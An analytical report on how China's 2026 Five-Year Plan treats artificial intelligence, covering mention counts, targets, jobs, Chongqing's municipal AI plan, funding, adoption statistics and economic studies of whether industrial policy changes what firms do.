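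Using AI to watch crowds for troublemakers may threaten people's liberty in a way that using it to warn of landslides does not. Chapter 13 covers both uses in a few lines and sets no separate limits on police use. Chapter 14 promises action against breaches of privacy but doesn't specify whether that would restrain the authorities as well as companies.

### Uses in other chapters

Under chapter 11, universities are also to expand degree subjects in AI and integrated circuits on an "extraordinary" (超常规) scale. Box 15 adds 200 training bases, run jointly by vocational schools and industry, for key sectors including AI, chips and the low-altitude economy.

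Chapter 17 applies AI to public procurement. The planners want common platforms for tenders and for purchasing by governments, public institutions and state-owned enterprises, with AI and big-data supervision to make every stage of a project visible. Such software could look for signs of collusion, such as the same few companies taking turns to win. This is one of the plan's clearest cases of AI as a practical tool, because the chapter is about removing local barriers to trade, not developing AI for its own sake.

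In chapter 22, the government treats AI as an export industry, encouraging AI companies and internet platforms to find uses for their products abroad.

### Jobs

The planners treat AI as a source of jobs in one chapter and as a possible threat to them in another. In Chapter 13, they promise to strengthen "the job-creation effects of AI" (人工智能的就业创造效应) and, in the same sentence, to run a campaign to improve the whole population's digital skills. In Chapter 41, on employment, they promise a comprehensive response to how changes in the external environment and new technologies such as AI affect jobs. "External environment" most likely refers to trade conflict and weak foreign demand, so the planners are listing AI alongside an economic shock.

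Box 18 turns the second promise into a task. The government is to set up a mechanism to survey AI's effect on employment and respond to it, with more support for keeping jobs, retraining for people who change occupation, and help in finding work. Other parts of chapter 41 could serve the same purpose without naming AI:

- **Assessment:** officials are to examine how major policies, projects and industrial investments affect employment.
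- **Training:** subsidies are to go directly to companies and trainees, and unemployment insurance funds can help pay for courses.
- **Warning:** better statistics are to give early notice of job losses, and a separate mechanism is to prevent large-scale unemployment.
- **Labour-intensive industries:** foreign trade, construction, hotels and restaurants are to receive continued support because they employ so many people.

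Box 10 suggests how the planners hope to avoid a conflict between AI and employment. They want robots and other embodied AI in jobs that are dangerous or that employers can't fill, where a machine displaces few willing workers. This works for mines and chemical plants, but it doesn't cover software, finance and business services, where the same box promotes AI agents. Those industries employ many graduates, whom the planners single out for help in chapter 41.

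The net effect on jobs also doesn't show who loses work. If AI removes 1,000 clerical jobs in one city and creates 1,200 technician jobs in another, employment rises by 200, but a 50-year-old clerk may not be able to take any of the new jobs. The plan relies mainly on retraining but doesn't estimate how many people will need it. It also places no special duty on employers who replace staff with AI, such as giving a notice period or contributing to the cost of retraining.

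The unemployment target leaves some room for job losses. The government wants the urban surveyed unemployment rate to stay below 5.5 per cent, and it was 5.2 per cent in 2025. The target is also anticipatory rather than binding.

*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* describes employment as a distinct and prominent concern that recurs across the plan's sections, and predicts it will remain one until 2030. The newsletter also reports that China announced a separate policy document on AI and employment earlier in 2026. This attention to jobs is good evidence that the planners expect AI to affect the economy broadly, since they see no need for a similar survey of how quantum computing or nuclear fusion will affect jobs.

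### What would make AI the foundation

"Foundation of the economy" can mean that AI is useful in every industry, or that the other industries depend on it. The 15th Five-Year Plan clearly supports the first reading. The second is a much stronger claim. If the plan makes it too, AI should be among the main goals and measured in the headline indicators. It should also appear in the chapters on steel, farming or health, where officials in those fields look for their tasks. And the plan should refer to AI more often as a means to something else than as a product in its own right.

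The last of these can be counted by sorting each of the draft's 52 mentions by hand into one of four categories. AI is a *means* when someone uses it to do something else, such as teaching or checking tenders. It is a *product* when people are to research, make or sell AI itself. A mention counts as an *input* if it concerns something AI needs, such as chips, training data or graduates. AI is an *object of regulation* when officials are to govern it, make it safer or deal with its effects, including those on jobs. A heading takes the category of the text below it.

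| Role of AI | Where the mentions are | Running text | Boxes | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means | Introduction to Part Four; chapters 13 and 17; Box 10 | 9 | 11 | 20 | 38% |
| Object of regulation | Chapters 14, 24 and 41; Boxes 8, 10 and 18 | 8 | 6 | 14 | 27% |
| Product | Chapters 8, 12, 13, 14, 22 and 23; Boxes 8 and 10 | 8 | 3 | 11 | 21% |
| Input | Chapters 11, 12, 13 and 14; Boxes 8 and 15 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 13% |
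| All | | 30 | 22 | 52 | 100% |

The shares add up to 99 because of rounding. AI appears as a means almost twice as often as it appears as a product, which supports the view that it is the foundation of the economy. But most of that difference comes from Box 10. In the running text, where the planners set general directions, nine mentions treat AI as a means and eight as a product.

Some of these classifications are debatable. The pilot bases for AI applications, counted here as an input, could count as a means, and so could the planned international centres for cooperation on applications and the AI Plus label above them. That would raise the share of means to 23 of 52 mentions, or 44 per cent. A stricter reader might remove four mentions: the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial application, the job-creation effects, the joint research with other fields, and the label for consumption,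 which is a heading for a list of products. That would leave 16, or 31 per cent. Under either reading, means is the largest category but accounts for less than half of the mentions.

The result also depends on whether headings are counted. Without the eight mentions in box titles and labels, 14 of the remaining 44 are about using AI ("means"), only one more than are about controlling AI and its effects ("regulation").

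By the same rules, five of the six mentions of AI in the 2021 plan's running text refer to it as a product and one as something to regulate. None refers to it as a means, unless "AI security technology" meant AI that protects other systems. AI's role has therefore changed, though by less than "foundation" implies.

### Goals and indicators

Chapter 3 lists seven main goals for 2030: high-quality growth, scientific and technological self-reliance, reform, social and cultural progress, better living standards, a cleaner environment and national security. AI does not appear in any of them. The broader words 智能 ("intelligent") and 数智 ("digital-intelligent") are also missing from all of Part One, including the guiding principles and the review of China's situation, so the absence isn't a matter of terminology. Part One does mention a new technological revolution and "new quality productive forces"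 (新质生产力), Xi Jinping's term for growth based on innovation. Both surely include AI, but also biotechnology and new energy.

Among the 20 headline indicators, the nearest to AI is the share of GDP from the core industries of the digital economy, which is to rise from 10.5 per cent in 2024 to 12.5 per cent in 2030. The target implies a growth rate relative to the rest of the economy. If these industries grow by a fraction *d* each year and GDP by *g*, then

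((1 + *d*) / (1 + *g*))⁶ = 12.5 / 10.5,

which makes (1 + *d*) / (1 + *g*) about 1.03. The digital industries would have to outgrow the economy by roughly 3 per cent a year. Between 2020 and 2024, when their share rose from 7.8 to 10.5 per cent, they outgrew it by almost 8 per cent a year. The planners have thus set a target that these industries could meet while slowing down considerably, in the same plan that promises a "revolutionary leap" in productive forces.

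Chinese planners may have chosen a figure they were sure to reach, as they did in 2021. The indicator is also a poor test of whether AI has become a foundation of the economy, because it covers the industries that make digital products and services, while a foundation would raise productivity in other industries. If a steelworks uses AI to save energy, most of the gain appears in the value added of steel, and the digital share could even fall as a result.

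The plan does have an indicator for that. Labour productivity, or output per worker, is to grow faster than GDP. But if China's workforce keeps shrinking, the government will meet this target however little AI contributes, because output per worker grows faster than total output whenever the number of workers falls. The plan's figures for 2025, 5 per cent growth in GDP and 6.1 per cent in productivity, imply that the number of workers fell by about 1 per cent.

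*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* reports that the head of the NDRC, Zheng Shanjie, projected more than 10 trillion yuan of AI-related industrial output by 2030, a figure that isn't in the plan itself. It would be about 7 per cent of the 140 trillion yuan that China's GDP had reached by 2025, but this comparison overstates AI's share of the economy. Output includes the cost of materials and services bought from other companies, which GDP leaves out, and GDP will be larger by 2030. AI would be a big industry on this measure, but the projection doesn't measure how much other industries would depend on it.

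### The chapters on other industries

Part Two, on the industrial system, is the hardest part to reconcile with the idea that AI is the foundation of the economy. Its title calls for strengthening 实体经济根基, the "foundations of the real economy", and its first sentence tells officials to focus economic development on the real economy. The planners want manufacturing to keep a "reasonable share" of the economy and advanced manufacturing to be the "backbone" (骨干) of the industrial system. The part's running text doesn't use the full term for AI in either the draft or the Chinese government's adopted version.

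The plan's lists of industries also leave out AI as such. The emerging industries include new energy, robots and aerospace, and the future industries include quantum technology, hydrogen, brain-computer interfaces and embodied AI. The planners may have omitted AI because they no longer think of it as an industry, which would support reading it as the foundation of the economy. Or they may have left it to Part Four because the digital economy has long had its own part of the plan. The second explanation is simpler, since the 2021 plan also left AI out of its main list of emerging industries.

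In its plans for industry, the document treats AI as one of several ways to improve manufacturing, on a level with cleaner production, and doesn't make manufacturing depend on it. Some of the wording could still support the foundation reading. "Intelligent" development comes first among the plan's three directions for industry, and Chapter 4 calls for digital-intelligent and green technologies to "empower" traditional industries such as steel, petrochemicals and shipbuilding. It is also fair to object to relying on the count, because a technology can be basic without being named often, as electricity is to a modern factory.

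Part Eight, on agriculture, weakens the case further. It covers seeds, soil, machinery, credit and land rights but does not mention AI, or intelligent or smart technology, under any of the usual names. The tasks for smart farming are in other parts, mainly Part Four, with work on intelligent farm machinery in Box 2.

The evidence that the plan treats AI as the foundation of the economy is much stronger within Part Four. AI Plus covers every broad area of the economy and society, and the introduction to chapter 13 describes AI as "empowering a thousand trades and industries" (赋能千行百业). In 2021, the planners could have deleted AI from their lists without disturbing the rest, whereas deleting it from the 2026 plan would remove Box 10 and leave chapter 13 without its main programme. But the chapters on grain, housing, railways and pensions would barely change.

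The verb "empower" (赋能) is weak evidence that the plan makes AI the foundation of the Chinese economy, because the plan also uses it for culture, which is not regarded as that foundation. Chapter 35, on the culture industry, calls for culture to "empower economic and social development" (赋能经济社会发展), the same words that the introduction to Part Four uses for AI Plus. AI differs from culture in the list of tasks that the plan attaches to the verb.

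Even chapter 13 covers more than AI. Its running text and headings use 数智 ("digital and intelligent") 12 times and 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence") nine times. The planners often don't separate AI from databases, networks and online services, probably because the officials and companies carrying out the work can't separate them either. This broader mix of technologies has the best claim to run through the whole plan.

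### How analysts read the change

Paul Triolo makes the strongest claim in the DigiChina forum, that AI is now the "organizing logic" for a broad industrial transformation. He reasons that AI Plus links AI to science, industry, culture, public services and governance, and that the government is building computing power, algorithms and data together to support it. This describes Part Four well, because the planners start from the uses of AI and work back to what those uses need, including electricity and cheaper computing for small companies.

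The claim is weaker as a description of the plan's industrial policy. Triolo also notes that the plan places embodied AI on the same tier as quantum technology, brain-computer interfaces, 6G and nuclear fusion. This follows the old pattern of listing a form of AI as one priority among several. An organising logic should explain why the other priorities are in the plan, and AI doesn't explain fusion or hydrogen.

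Triolo's own account suggests that self-reliance, rather than AI, could be the plan's centre. He calls its technology agenda "sharper" and "more security-driven" than the last one, and sees an unprecedented emphasis on self-reliance. He thinks the government wants control over technologies, from processors to industrial software, that foreign governments could otherwise cut off. The plan's text supports this reading in ways it doesn't support the AI reading. Self-reliance is one of the seven main goals and the title of Part Three. The planners promise "extraordinary measures" for integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing, but not for AI.

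Manufacturing has a similar claim to being the foundation of the economy. The 2021 plan put the part on innovation before the part on industry, and the 2026 plan reversed the order. Mei Danowski, writing in the same forum about cybersecurity, points out that Part Two names five fields in which China wants to become a "superpower" (强国): manufacturing, quality, aerospace, transport and cyberspace. The list does not include AI.

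These readings can be compatible, because self-reliance is mainly about who supplies a technology and AI Plus is about who uses it. A factory that runs a Chinese model on Chinese chips serves both aims and also supports manufacturing. The two aims would conflict if domestic chips were so scarce or slow that they held back the use of AI. The government would then have to decide whether to buy more foreign hardware, and the plan's repeated stress on self-reliance suggests the government would be reluctant.

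Martin Chorzempa makes a more modest claim. He says AI was a "sideshow" in the last plan, one item on a list of important technologies, and has since become "a key part" of what the government wants for the economy and society. He bases this on the number of mentions and on the separate action plan for AI Plus. His comparison of six mentions with 52 probably exaggerates the increase, but his conclusion doesn't depend on the exact ratio. It also fits the classification, in which AI was mostly a thing to research in 2021 and is now most often a thing to use. The plan's structure makes other things key parts too, such as manufacturing and self-reliance, and his wording allows for that.

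*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* agrees that AI has risen in status, and describes the shift as one from frontier research to productive use. But it finds no sharp break with the policy of 2024 and 2025, because much of the plan's wording repeats the AI Plus opinions almost word for word. This is compatible with Triolo and Chorzempa's account, because they compare the new plan with the one from 2021. That comparison makes the change in March 2026 look sudden, but most of chapter 13 would have been familiar to provincial officials who had received the State Council's instructions the previous August.

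## How wording in the plan becomes targets, money and projects

The 2026 plan calls for AI in factories, clinics and government offices, but mostly leaves the amounts, dates and names to others. On 31 July 2026, Chongqing, a municipality in south-west China, issued its own AI plan for the same five years, with two targets that are not in the national plan. According to the text published by the Chinese government, the city wants the core industries of the "intelligent economy" to be worth more than 250 billion yuan by 2030. It also wants "new-generation AI terminals, agents and the like" to reach a penetration rate above 90 per cent.

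### From the national plan to a city's plan

Chapter 62 of the 2026 plan, on implementation, provides for regional plans and for national special plans, which ministries write on single subjects alongside the main plan. Ministries and local governments must then draw up arrangements that officials can carry out and assess. Each year's national plan covers a share of the tasks and indicators. The NDRC (2026) presented the latest annual plan in March, together with its report on 2025.

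The chapter also has a slogan saying that projects follow the plan, money and other inputs follow the projects, and supervision follows both. The other inputs include land, which the state allocates, so a data centre on a plan's project list can more easily get a site and a permit as well as funds.

AI depends on the weaker of the chapter's two routes to implementation. The national plan sets no binding indicator for AI, and the government promises only a favourable environment for meeting anticipatory indicators and developing industry.

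Ministries fill in some of the detail. The "AI + Manufacturing" opinions, translated by CSET, have two appendices on using large models in industries such as new materials, aerospace, pharmaceuticals and semiconductors. The US-China Business Council's *China's Industrial Policy in the 15th Five-Year Plan* advises foreign companies to wait for the sectoral and provincial plans to see more clearly how Beijing will pursue its priorities.

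Chongqing's plan is one of these, and much of it has a recognisable source.

| National wording | Chongqing's version |
|---|---|
| Above 90 per cent use of new-generation terminals and agents by 2030 (State Council, August 2025) | The same target for the same year |
| "Explore development paths" for 通用人工智能 (chapter 12) | A city institute to develop systems that generalise across fields, learn by themselves and make "value-driven" decisions |
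| National pilot bases for AI applications (Box 10) | A national base for AI in recruitment and other personnel services, with more planned for health insurance, public safety and river shipping |
| A response to AI's effect on jobs (Box 18) | The same promise, plus a platform to predict unemployment risks |
| Clusters of data centres at national hubs (chapter 12) | Five times as much AI computing capacity as in 2025 |

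The second row bears on the dispute over whether 通用人工智能 means artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI. Chongqing's officials evidently took it to mean the former, since present models already serve many purposes. One city's reading doesn't settle what the national drafters meant, but it shows that a local government with an institute to promote can turn a cautious verb in the national plan into something more ambitious.

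Chongqing's plan has 13 indicators, 11 of which are anticipatory, including the 250 billion yuan and 90 per cent targets. The two binding indicators limit illegal information to 5 per cent of training data and require at least 90 per cent of what models generate to pass inspection. City officials must therefore control what models produce, but need only encourage people to use them.

### How 50 billion yuan became 250 billion

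Chongqing's planning commission circulated a draft for comment before the final version, and the Chinese government has published that draft too. The two versions give very different numbers for the city in the same year.

| Indicator | Draft: 2025 | Draft: 2030 | Final: 2025 | Final: 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core industry, billion yuan | 21.1 | 50 | none given | 250 |
| AI companies | 89 | 200 | 392 | 1,000 |
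| High-quality datasets | 340 | 5,000 | 85 | 5,000 |
| Combined AI Plus applications | 100 | 300 | 30 | 200 |
| AI computing capacity, petaflops | 24,000 | 110,000 | 30,000 | 150,000 |
| Use of new terminals and agents | none given | 90% | none given | 90% |

Chongqing's count of AI companies for 2025 rose by 303 between one version and the next, so its officials must have changed the definition of an AI company or found many that they had missed. The number of datasets fell by three-quarters, presumably because of a stricter quality test.

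The industry target rose from 50 billion yuan for the "core AI industry" in the draft to 250 billion yuan for the "core industries of the intelligent economy" in the final plan. The second category is wider, but the plan doesn't list what belongs to it. The draft also used this wider category and estimated that it produced about 2 per cent of the city's GDP in 2025, but the final plan leaves the 2025 column blank.

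How ambitious the target is depends on what the new category covers. Compared with the core AI industry in 2025, 250 billion yuan would mean almost twelvefold growth in five years. But the draft also put Chongqing's "core and related" AI industries at more than 200 billion yuan. If the new category is close to that one, those industries need to grow by less than a quarter in total, or under 5 per cent a year.

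Chongqing's draft plan had a third binding indicator, which required Chinese products to make up at least 60 per cent of core AI hardware and software. The final plan dropped it. The plan still supports domestic chips and the programs that run on them, which are a national priority, but its commitment is weaker because officials have no quota to meet. Chongqing may have doubted that it could get enough good domestic chips, or it may have wanted to avoid complaints from foreign suppliers.

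### The national projection of 10 trillion yuan

The same uncertainty affects the NDRC's projection of more than 10 trillion yuan for AI-related industries by the end of 2030. Zheng Shanjie gave that figure at a press conference on 6 March, according to Xinhua's *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030* (2026). He also projected 10 trillion yuan for six "emerging pillar industries", which had produced almost 6 trillion in 2025. Xinhua's *China's emerging pillar industries to surpass 10t yuan in 2030* (2026) lists them as integrated circuits, aerospace, biomedicine, the low-altitude economy, energy storage and intelligent robots. The two projections are easy to confuse, and they can't be added together because AI chips and robots probably count towards both.

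In July, an NDRC official put AI-related industries at more than 1 trillion yuan in 2025 and forecast growth of at least 30 per cent for 2026, the Chinese government reported. To get from 1 trillion to 10 trillion in five years, the industries would have to grow each year by

(10 / 1)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 58 per cent.

At 30 per cent a year they would reach only 3.7 trillion. The industry ministry's figure for 2025 is slightly higher, at 1.2 trillion yuan for the "core" AI industry. From that base, the required growth rate is 53 per cent a year, and growth of 30 per cent would lead to about 4.5 trillion. So either growth speeds up a great deal, or the NDRC is counting a broader group of industries for 2030 than for 2025.

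In Chongqing's draft, core and related industries together were more than nine times as large as the core alone, which suggests how much a broader group could matter. If that ratio held nationally, China's total would have passed 10 trillion yuan in 2025. The ratio may well be lower elsewhere, since Chongqing makes many cars and computers that officials can count as related to AI. Still, the projection means little until the NDRC publishes a list of what it includes.

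Other provinces use different measures. Zhejiang, on the east coast, wants its larger companies in the core AI industry to earn 1.2 trillion yuan in revenue by 2030, according to the Chinese government. That equals the industry ministry's figure for all of China in 2025.

### Where the money comes from

Chongqing's plan has no total budget, but it includes support measures, most of which lower the price of computing. The city will issue more "computing vouchers" (算力券), which help companies pay to rent computing capacity for training or running models. It will also seek vouchers from the national government, and it encourages districts to offer one-person AI companies cheap or free desks.

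Banks are to offer "computing loans" (算力贷) and to accept algorithms, patents and the right to use data as collateral. This would help young companies that own no buildings or machines. It is also risky for the banks, because an algorithm can quickly lose most of its value when a competitor releases a better one for free.

Paul Triolo reports in the DigiChina forum that major national banks were increasing their lending to technology firms in early March, before the legislature voted on the plan. Some aimed to increase loans to innovative companies by about 30 per cent. Loans to small and medium-sized technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025. Triolo calls this "financial plumbing" for the plan. But these figures cover all kinds of technology, not only AI, and banks that were already increasing their technology loans may have needed little prompting from the plan.

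AI's share of public investment is also hard to separate out. MNI's *China's 2026 GDP Growth Likely CNY6 Trillion* (2026) reports Zheng's forecast of more than 7 trillion yuan in new government-led investment, in areas that include AI, transport, education and medical care. Caixin Global's *China to upgrade traditional industries, fuel hard tech in 2026* (2026) reports that the plan has 109 major projects, of which 26 per cent, or about 28, fall under industrial upgrading, future technology and innovation. It also reports 200 billion yuan for modernising traditional industries. Some of that money will pay for AI and some for ordinary machines, but nobody outside the ministries can tell how much goes to each.

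The state has more direct control over the companies it owns. The commission that supervises the central state-owned enterprises has published about 100 model uses of AI for them, covering 20 sectors, according to Science and Technology Daily's *'AI+' Initiative Powers Intelligent Transformation*. One is a system at the steelmaker China Baowu that manages a furnace from mixing materials to removing slag and brings in tens of millions of yuan a year. The commission has also told the state telecom operators to build AI computing clusters faster. A phrase in the plan can be close to an order for these companies, because the state also appoints their managers.

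More mentions of AI need not mean more public money overall. *Two Decades of Chinese Industry Subsidies* (Xiang, Yin and Zi, 2026), which uses the subsidies that China reported to the World Trade Organization between 2001 and 2022, finds that direct fiscal support grew quickly at first and then settled at about 0.8 per cent of GDP after 2008. The share hardly moved after that, although China wrote three Five-Year Plans in the period, each with its own priority technologies. The data cover only what China chose to report and will miss much of the support that companies receive through cheap loans. But if the share is still about the same, most of the money for AI is diverted from other uses or comes from existing programmes that officials have renamed.

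### What officials have reported since March

The pilot bases are the clearest example of wording in the plan that has led to physical sites. Each base gives companies in one industry shared computing power, models and data for their trials. China had more than 30 national bases by 1 December, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). The company Inspur Yunzhou is building one in Jinan for industrial software. That base is to carry out 20 demonstration projects and turn the results into a model that others can copy.

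At a press conference on 3 November, the NDRC's Wang Ruomeng explained how the bases fit into AI Plus, which the Chinese government says proceeds by "point, line and plane". The points are single uses in dangerous or tedious work, such as mining and disaster relief. The lines are whole industries, each with its pilot base. The plane is the set of policies and rules that apply everywhere.

Technical standards help an application spread from one factory to another because they let buyers compare products and connect them. Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026) reports that China had drawn up nearly 200 key AI standards by 26 August. That total is cumulative, and many of the standards must predate the plan.

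The same report puts China's AI computing capacity at 2,185 exaflops at the end of June. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. In March, a telecom executive had given a total of more than 1,590 exaflops in connection with 42 large clusters (Chinese Academy of Engineering, 2026). If both figures cover the same kinds of facility, capacity grew by about 37 per cent in a few months. Builders must have ordered most of those machines before the legislature approved the plan. Chongqing's 30,000 petaflops, or 30 exaflops, are less than 2 per cent of the June total.

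The World AI Cooperation Organisation, mentioned in Box 10, is now being set up. China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) reports that 38 countries have joined as founding members and that China is working to make the body operational.

Investment has risen in line with the plan, but the figures don't show that the plan caused the rise. The Chinese government reported in the People's Daily of 7 December that investment in the first ten months of 2026 rose by 59.6 per cent in electronic circuit manufacturing and by 13.8 per cent in integrated circuits. Companies worldwide were buying AI hardware in those months, and Chinese factories would have expanded to supply them under almost any plan.

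### What the penetration rate measures

Since March, the NDRC has said that AI's overall penetration rate in key industries has passed 80 per cent. Neither Xinhua nor the People's Daily specifies which industries are "key", or whether the rate refers to companies, factories, workers or tasks.

Other official figures are much lower, and most of them come with a clearer description.

| What officials counted | Share | Date |
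|---|---|---|
| AI in "key industries", no definition | Above 80% | Reported in December 2026 |
| People who use generative AI | Above 50% | First half of 2026 |
| "Key scenarios" in larger manufacturing firms that use AI | 34.2% | First half of 2026 |
| Larger manufacturers that use AI at all | Above 30% | End of September 2026 |
| Larger manufacturers that use large models | 10.6% | End of September 2026 |

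The three manufacturing figures are from Economic Daily, a Chinese government newspaper. "Larger" means annual turnover of at least 20 million yuan, and a "scenario" is a single use, such as checking parts for defects.

The figures needn't contradict each other. Suppose an industry has 100 factories and 30 of them use AI. The penetration rate is 30 per cent by number of factories. If those 30 make 80 per cent of the industry's output, the rate by output is 80 per cent. If the NDRC counts an industry once some of its companies use AI, the rate by industry is 100 per cent. The "key industries" may also include banking and telecommunications, which adopted AI earlier than most factories.

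The share of larger manufacturers that use AI is easier to track than the 80 per cent because officials have reported it more than once. It was above 30 per cent at the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). Industry ministry figures published by the Chinese government also put it above 30 per cent in the first half of 2026, and it was still above 30 per cent at the end of September. The share could have risen by several points over that time, but the ministry would probably have announced it if it had reached 40 per cent.

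All of these numbers come from state bodies or state newspapers, so they provide a check on the NDRC's figure, but not one independent of the government. The only outside estimate available is global. The consultancy McKinsey estimates that about 20 per cent of industrial companies use AI at scale in their core business, according to Xinhuanet's *AI应用加速渗透三大产业 场景与规模优势显现* (2026). This is a stricter test than whether a company uses AI at all. The nearest equivalent for China is probably the 10.6 per cent of manufacturers that use large models, though the two measures don't match closely, since a factory can depend on AI to inspect parts without using a large model.

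None of the five measures matches Chongqing's target, which concerns terminals and agents. The closest is the share of people who use generative AI, because most of them use it on a phone. More than 700 million people in China do so. As with the national target, progress depends heavily on what is counted. Chongqing may be more than halfway to its target if it counts people, but it is probably far from it if it counts companies with working agents.

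### Whether a mention in a plan changes what firms do

Economists have tested whether official favour of this kind has any effect. The usual method is called difference-in-differences. Researchers take firms that a policy targets and firms that it doesn't, and compare how much each group changed:

effect = (targeted after − targeted before) − (others after − others before).

If subsidies to targeted firms rose from 10 to 16 million yuan while those to other firms rose from 10 to 13 million, the estimated effect is 3 million yuan. Subtracting the other firms' increase removes the effect of anything that influenced all firms equally, such as a boom. The method works only if the two groups would have developed alike without the policy. Planners tend to choose industries that are already growing, and the estimate then includes growth that would have happened anyway.

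*Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?* (Branstetter and Li, 2022) examines a 2015 industrial programme that named ten sectors. According to a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford centre for research on China's economy, the study's broad group of targeted firms consists of listed firms that mentioned the programme in their annual reports, and its narrow group consists of those that also disclosed government money connected with it. The data cover 2011 to 2018. Targeted firms seem to have received more innovation subsidies, but Branstetter and Li found little statistical evidence that they spent more on research, obtained more patents or became more productive or profitable.

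A weakness of this design is that firms decide what to put in their annual reports. A company that wants a subsidy has good reason to mention the programme, whether or not it plans to do anything new. That would produce the result that Branstetter and Li report, more money without more innovation. It would also mean that the targeted group was partly made up of the firms that were best at seeking subsidies.

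Provincial plans help avoid this problem because governments, not firms, write them. *Market Based Innovation Policy*, a study of start-ups in Chinese business incubators, uses differences in which industries provinces favoured in their plans for 2016–2020. Local governments backed the chosen industries with cash subsidies, equity investments and tax benefits, so two similar start-ups in the same industry could get very different treatment in different provinces.

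Research on earlier Five-Year Plans has produced more favourable results than Branstetter and Li's. It tends to find that firms in promoted industries apply for more patents, with larger gains among small firms and in competitive industries. Exports of high-tech products that Chinese industrial policy targeted also gained 42 per cent more over five years than exports of products in the same industry that it never targeted.

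Patents and exports are easier to raise than productivity, which may explain much of the disagreement. If officials give money to firms that file patents, firms will file more of them, including some for ideas of little value. Exports are harder to fake, but a subsidised factory can export more while wasting a lot of resources. The evidence suggests that a place in a plan attracts money and activity, but it gives much less reason to believe that the money is well spent.

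None of these results applies directly to the 52 mentions of AI. The plan is less than a year old, and a more lasting problem is that difference-in-differences needs a group that the policy left out, while AI Plus covers almost everyone. Researchers will have to compare provinces that pushed AI hard with those that only wrote about it, and counting mentions is a poor way to tell them apart.

### Copied slogans, idle machines and duplicated projects

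Chongqing officials copied their 90 per cent target almost word for word from the State Council and set no baseline. They also promised to build a statistical system for the intelligent economy in line with national arrangements. For now, they can't measure the result they have promised and are waiting for Beijing to define it.

Copying also leads to duplication, because places that follow the same list end up in the same industries. Even within Chongqing, the municipal plan names 14 districts and development zones to build clusters of embodied AI companies, 12 for intelligent cars and eight for smart homes. A few may succeed, because suppliers benefit from being near each other, but splitting robot companies among 14 clusters in one municipality would lose most of that benefit. The national planners know the danger, and Chapter 62 of their plan calls for fewer and better plans and warns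 against making too many that achieve nothing.

Data centres are the costliest example. Kendra Schaefer describes a race to build them regardless of demand, yet Gao Wen, a computer scientist and a deputy to the legislature, said in March that the overall supply of computing power was still insufficient. Both can be right, because a company that needs to train a model can't use an old data centre without AI chips, or one too far away. Centres that suit the demand do fill up. One in Wuxi with 2,000 domestic AI chips opened in June and was running at full capacity in less than three months. Chongqing plans to convert existing computing centres for AI and to improve the energy efficiency of its old, small and scattered ones.

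Relabelling is harder to prove, because real work may have been given a new name. An official who wants to report progress on AI can, for example, choose between two figures for smart factories from the NDRC's press conference of 3 November. The Chinese government reported more than 56,000 smart factories, while China Daily reported more than 10,000 "advanced-level" ones in which AI is widely used. The larger figure presumably includes lower grades, where "smart" may mean little more than connected machines.

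Some projects fail for technical or financial reasons unrelated to officials. Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's think tank, told China Daily that the models aren't the main obstacle in manufacturing. Factories need very reliable systems and good data, every production line is different, and the cost is often too high. Machines and software in the same plant may also store data in incompatible formats, which keeps many applications at the trial stage. Zhu Keli, the head of a Chinese economic research institute, expects AI to spread first in mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics, where companies can measure what they gain. Zhu warns schools, hospitals and government offices against adopting AI just because others are.

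The planners try to address these problems through evaluation. Under chapter 62, the government monitors the plan continuously, assesses it at mid-term and at the end, and reports the mid-term results to the NPC's Standing Committee after the Party leadership has agreed. Auditors and the Party's discipline inspectors also help supervise the plan. Chongqing will hold its own mid-term and final assessments. Such reviews can show whether a planned data centre was built, but a target like the 250 billion yuan will be harder to verify because officials can still decide what counts towards it.

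### Companies that move before the order

Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management thinks the procurement discount and cheap electricity for domestic chips are enough to make firms adjust before anyone requires them to, so it is a mistake to look for a path from plan to order to action. Alibaba Cloud, for example, has shipped hundreds of thousands of AI chips of its own design and built clusters of domestic chips that serve more than 400 customers. Sun thinks it did so because subsidies made its own hardware more competitive.

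This is a good answer to the criticism that plans are only words, because a vague phrase can have a large effect if companies believe that money will follow it. A company that chooses its own project also has more reason than a district government to ask whether anyone will buy the result. But when firms act on a policy before it appears, its effect is harder to measure, because part of it falls into the "before" period and the comparison understates it.

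Sun's examples, though, are large technology companies, which follow policy closely and sell to the state, unlike the manufacturers that AI Plus is supposed to reach. A maker of washing-machine panels in Qingdao adopted an AI agent that programs its machine tools, and now saves more than 3 million yuan a year and a week of development time on each new order. Those savings are enough reason for a company like that to use AI. Almost 70 per cent of China's larger manufacturers had not reported any use of AI by September, and cheaper computing will lead them to adopt it only if they have a use for it.
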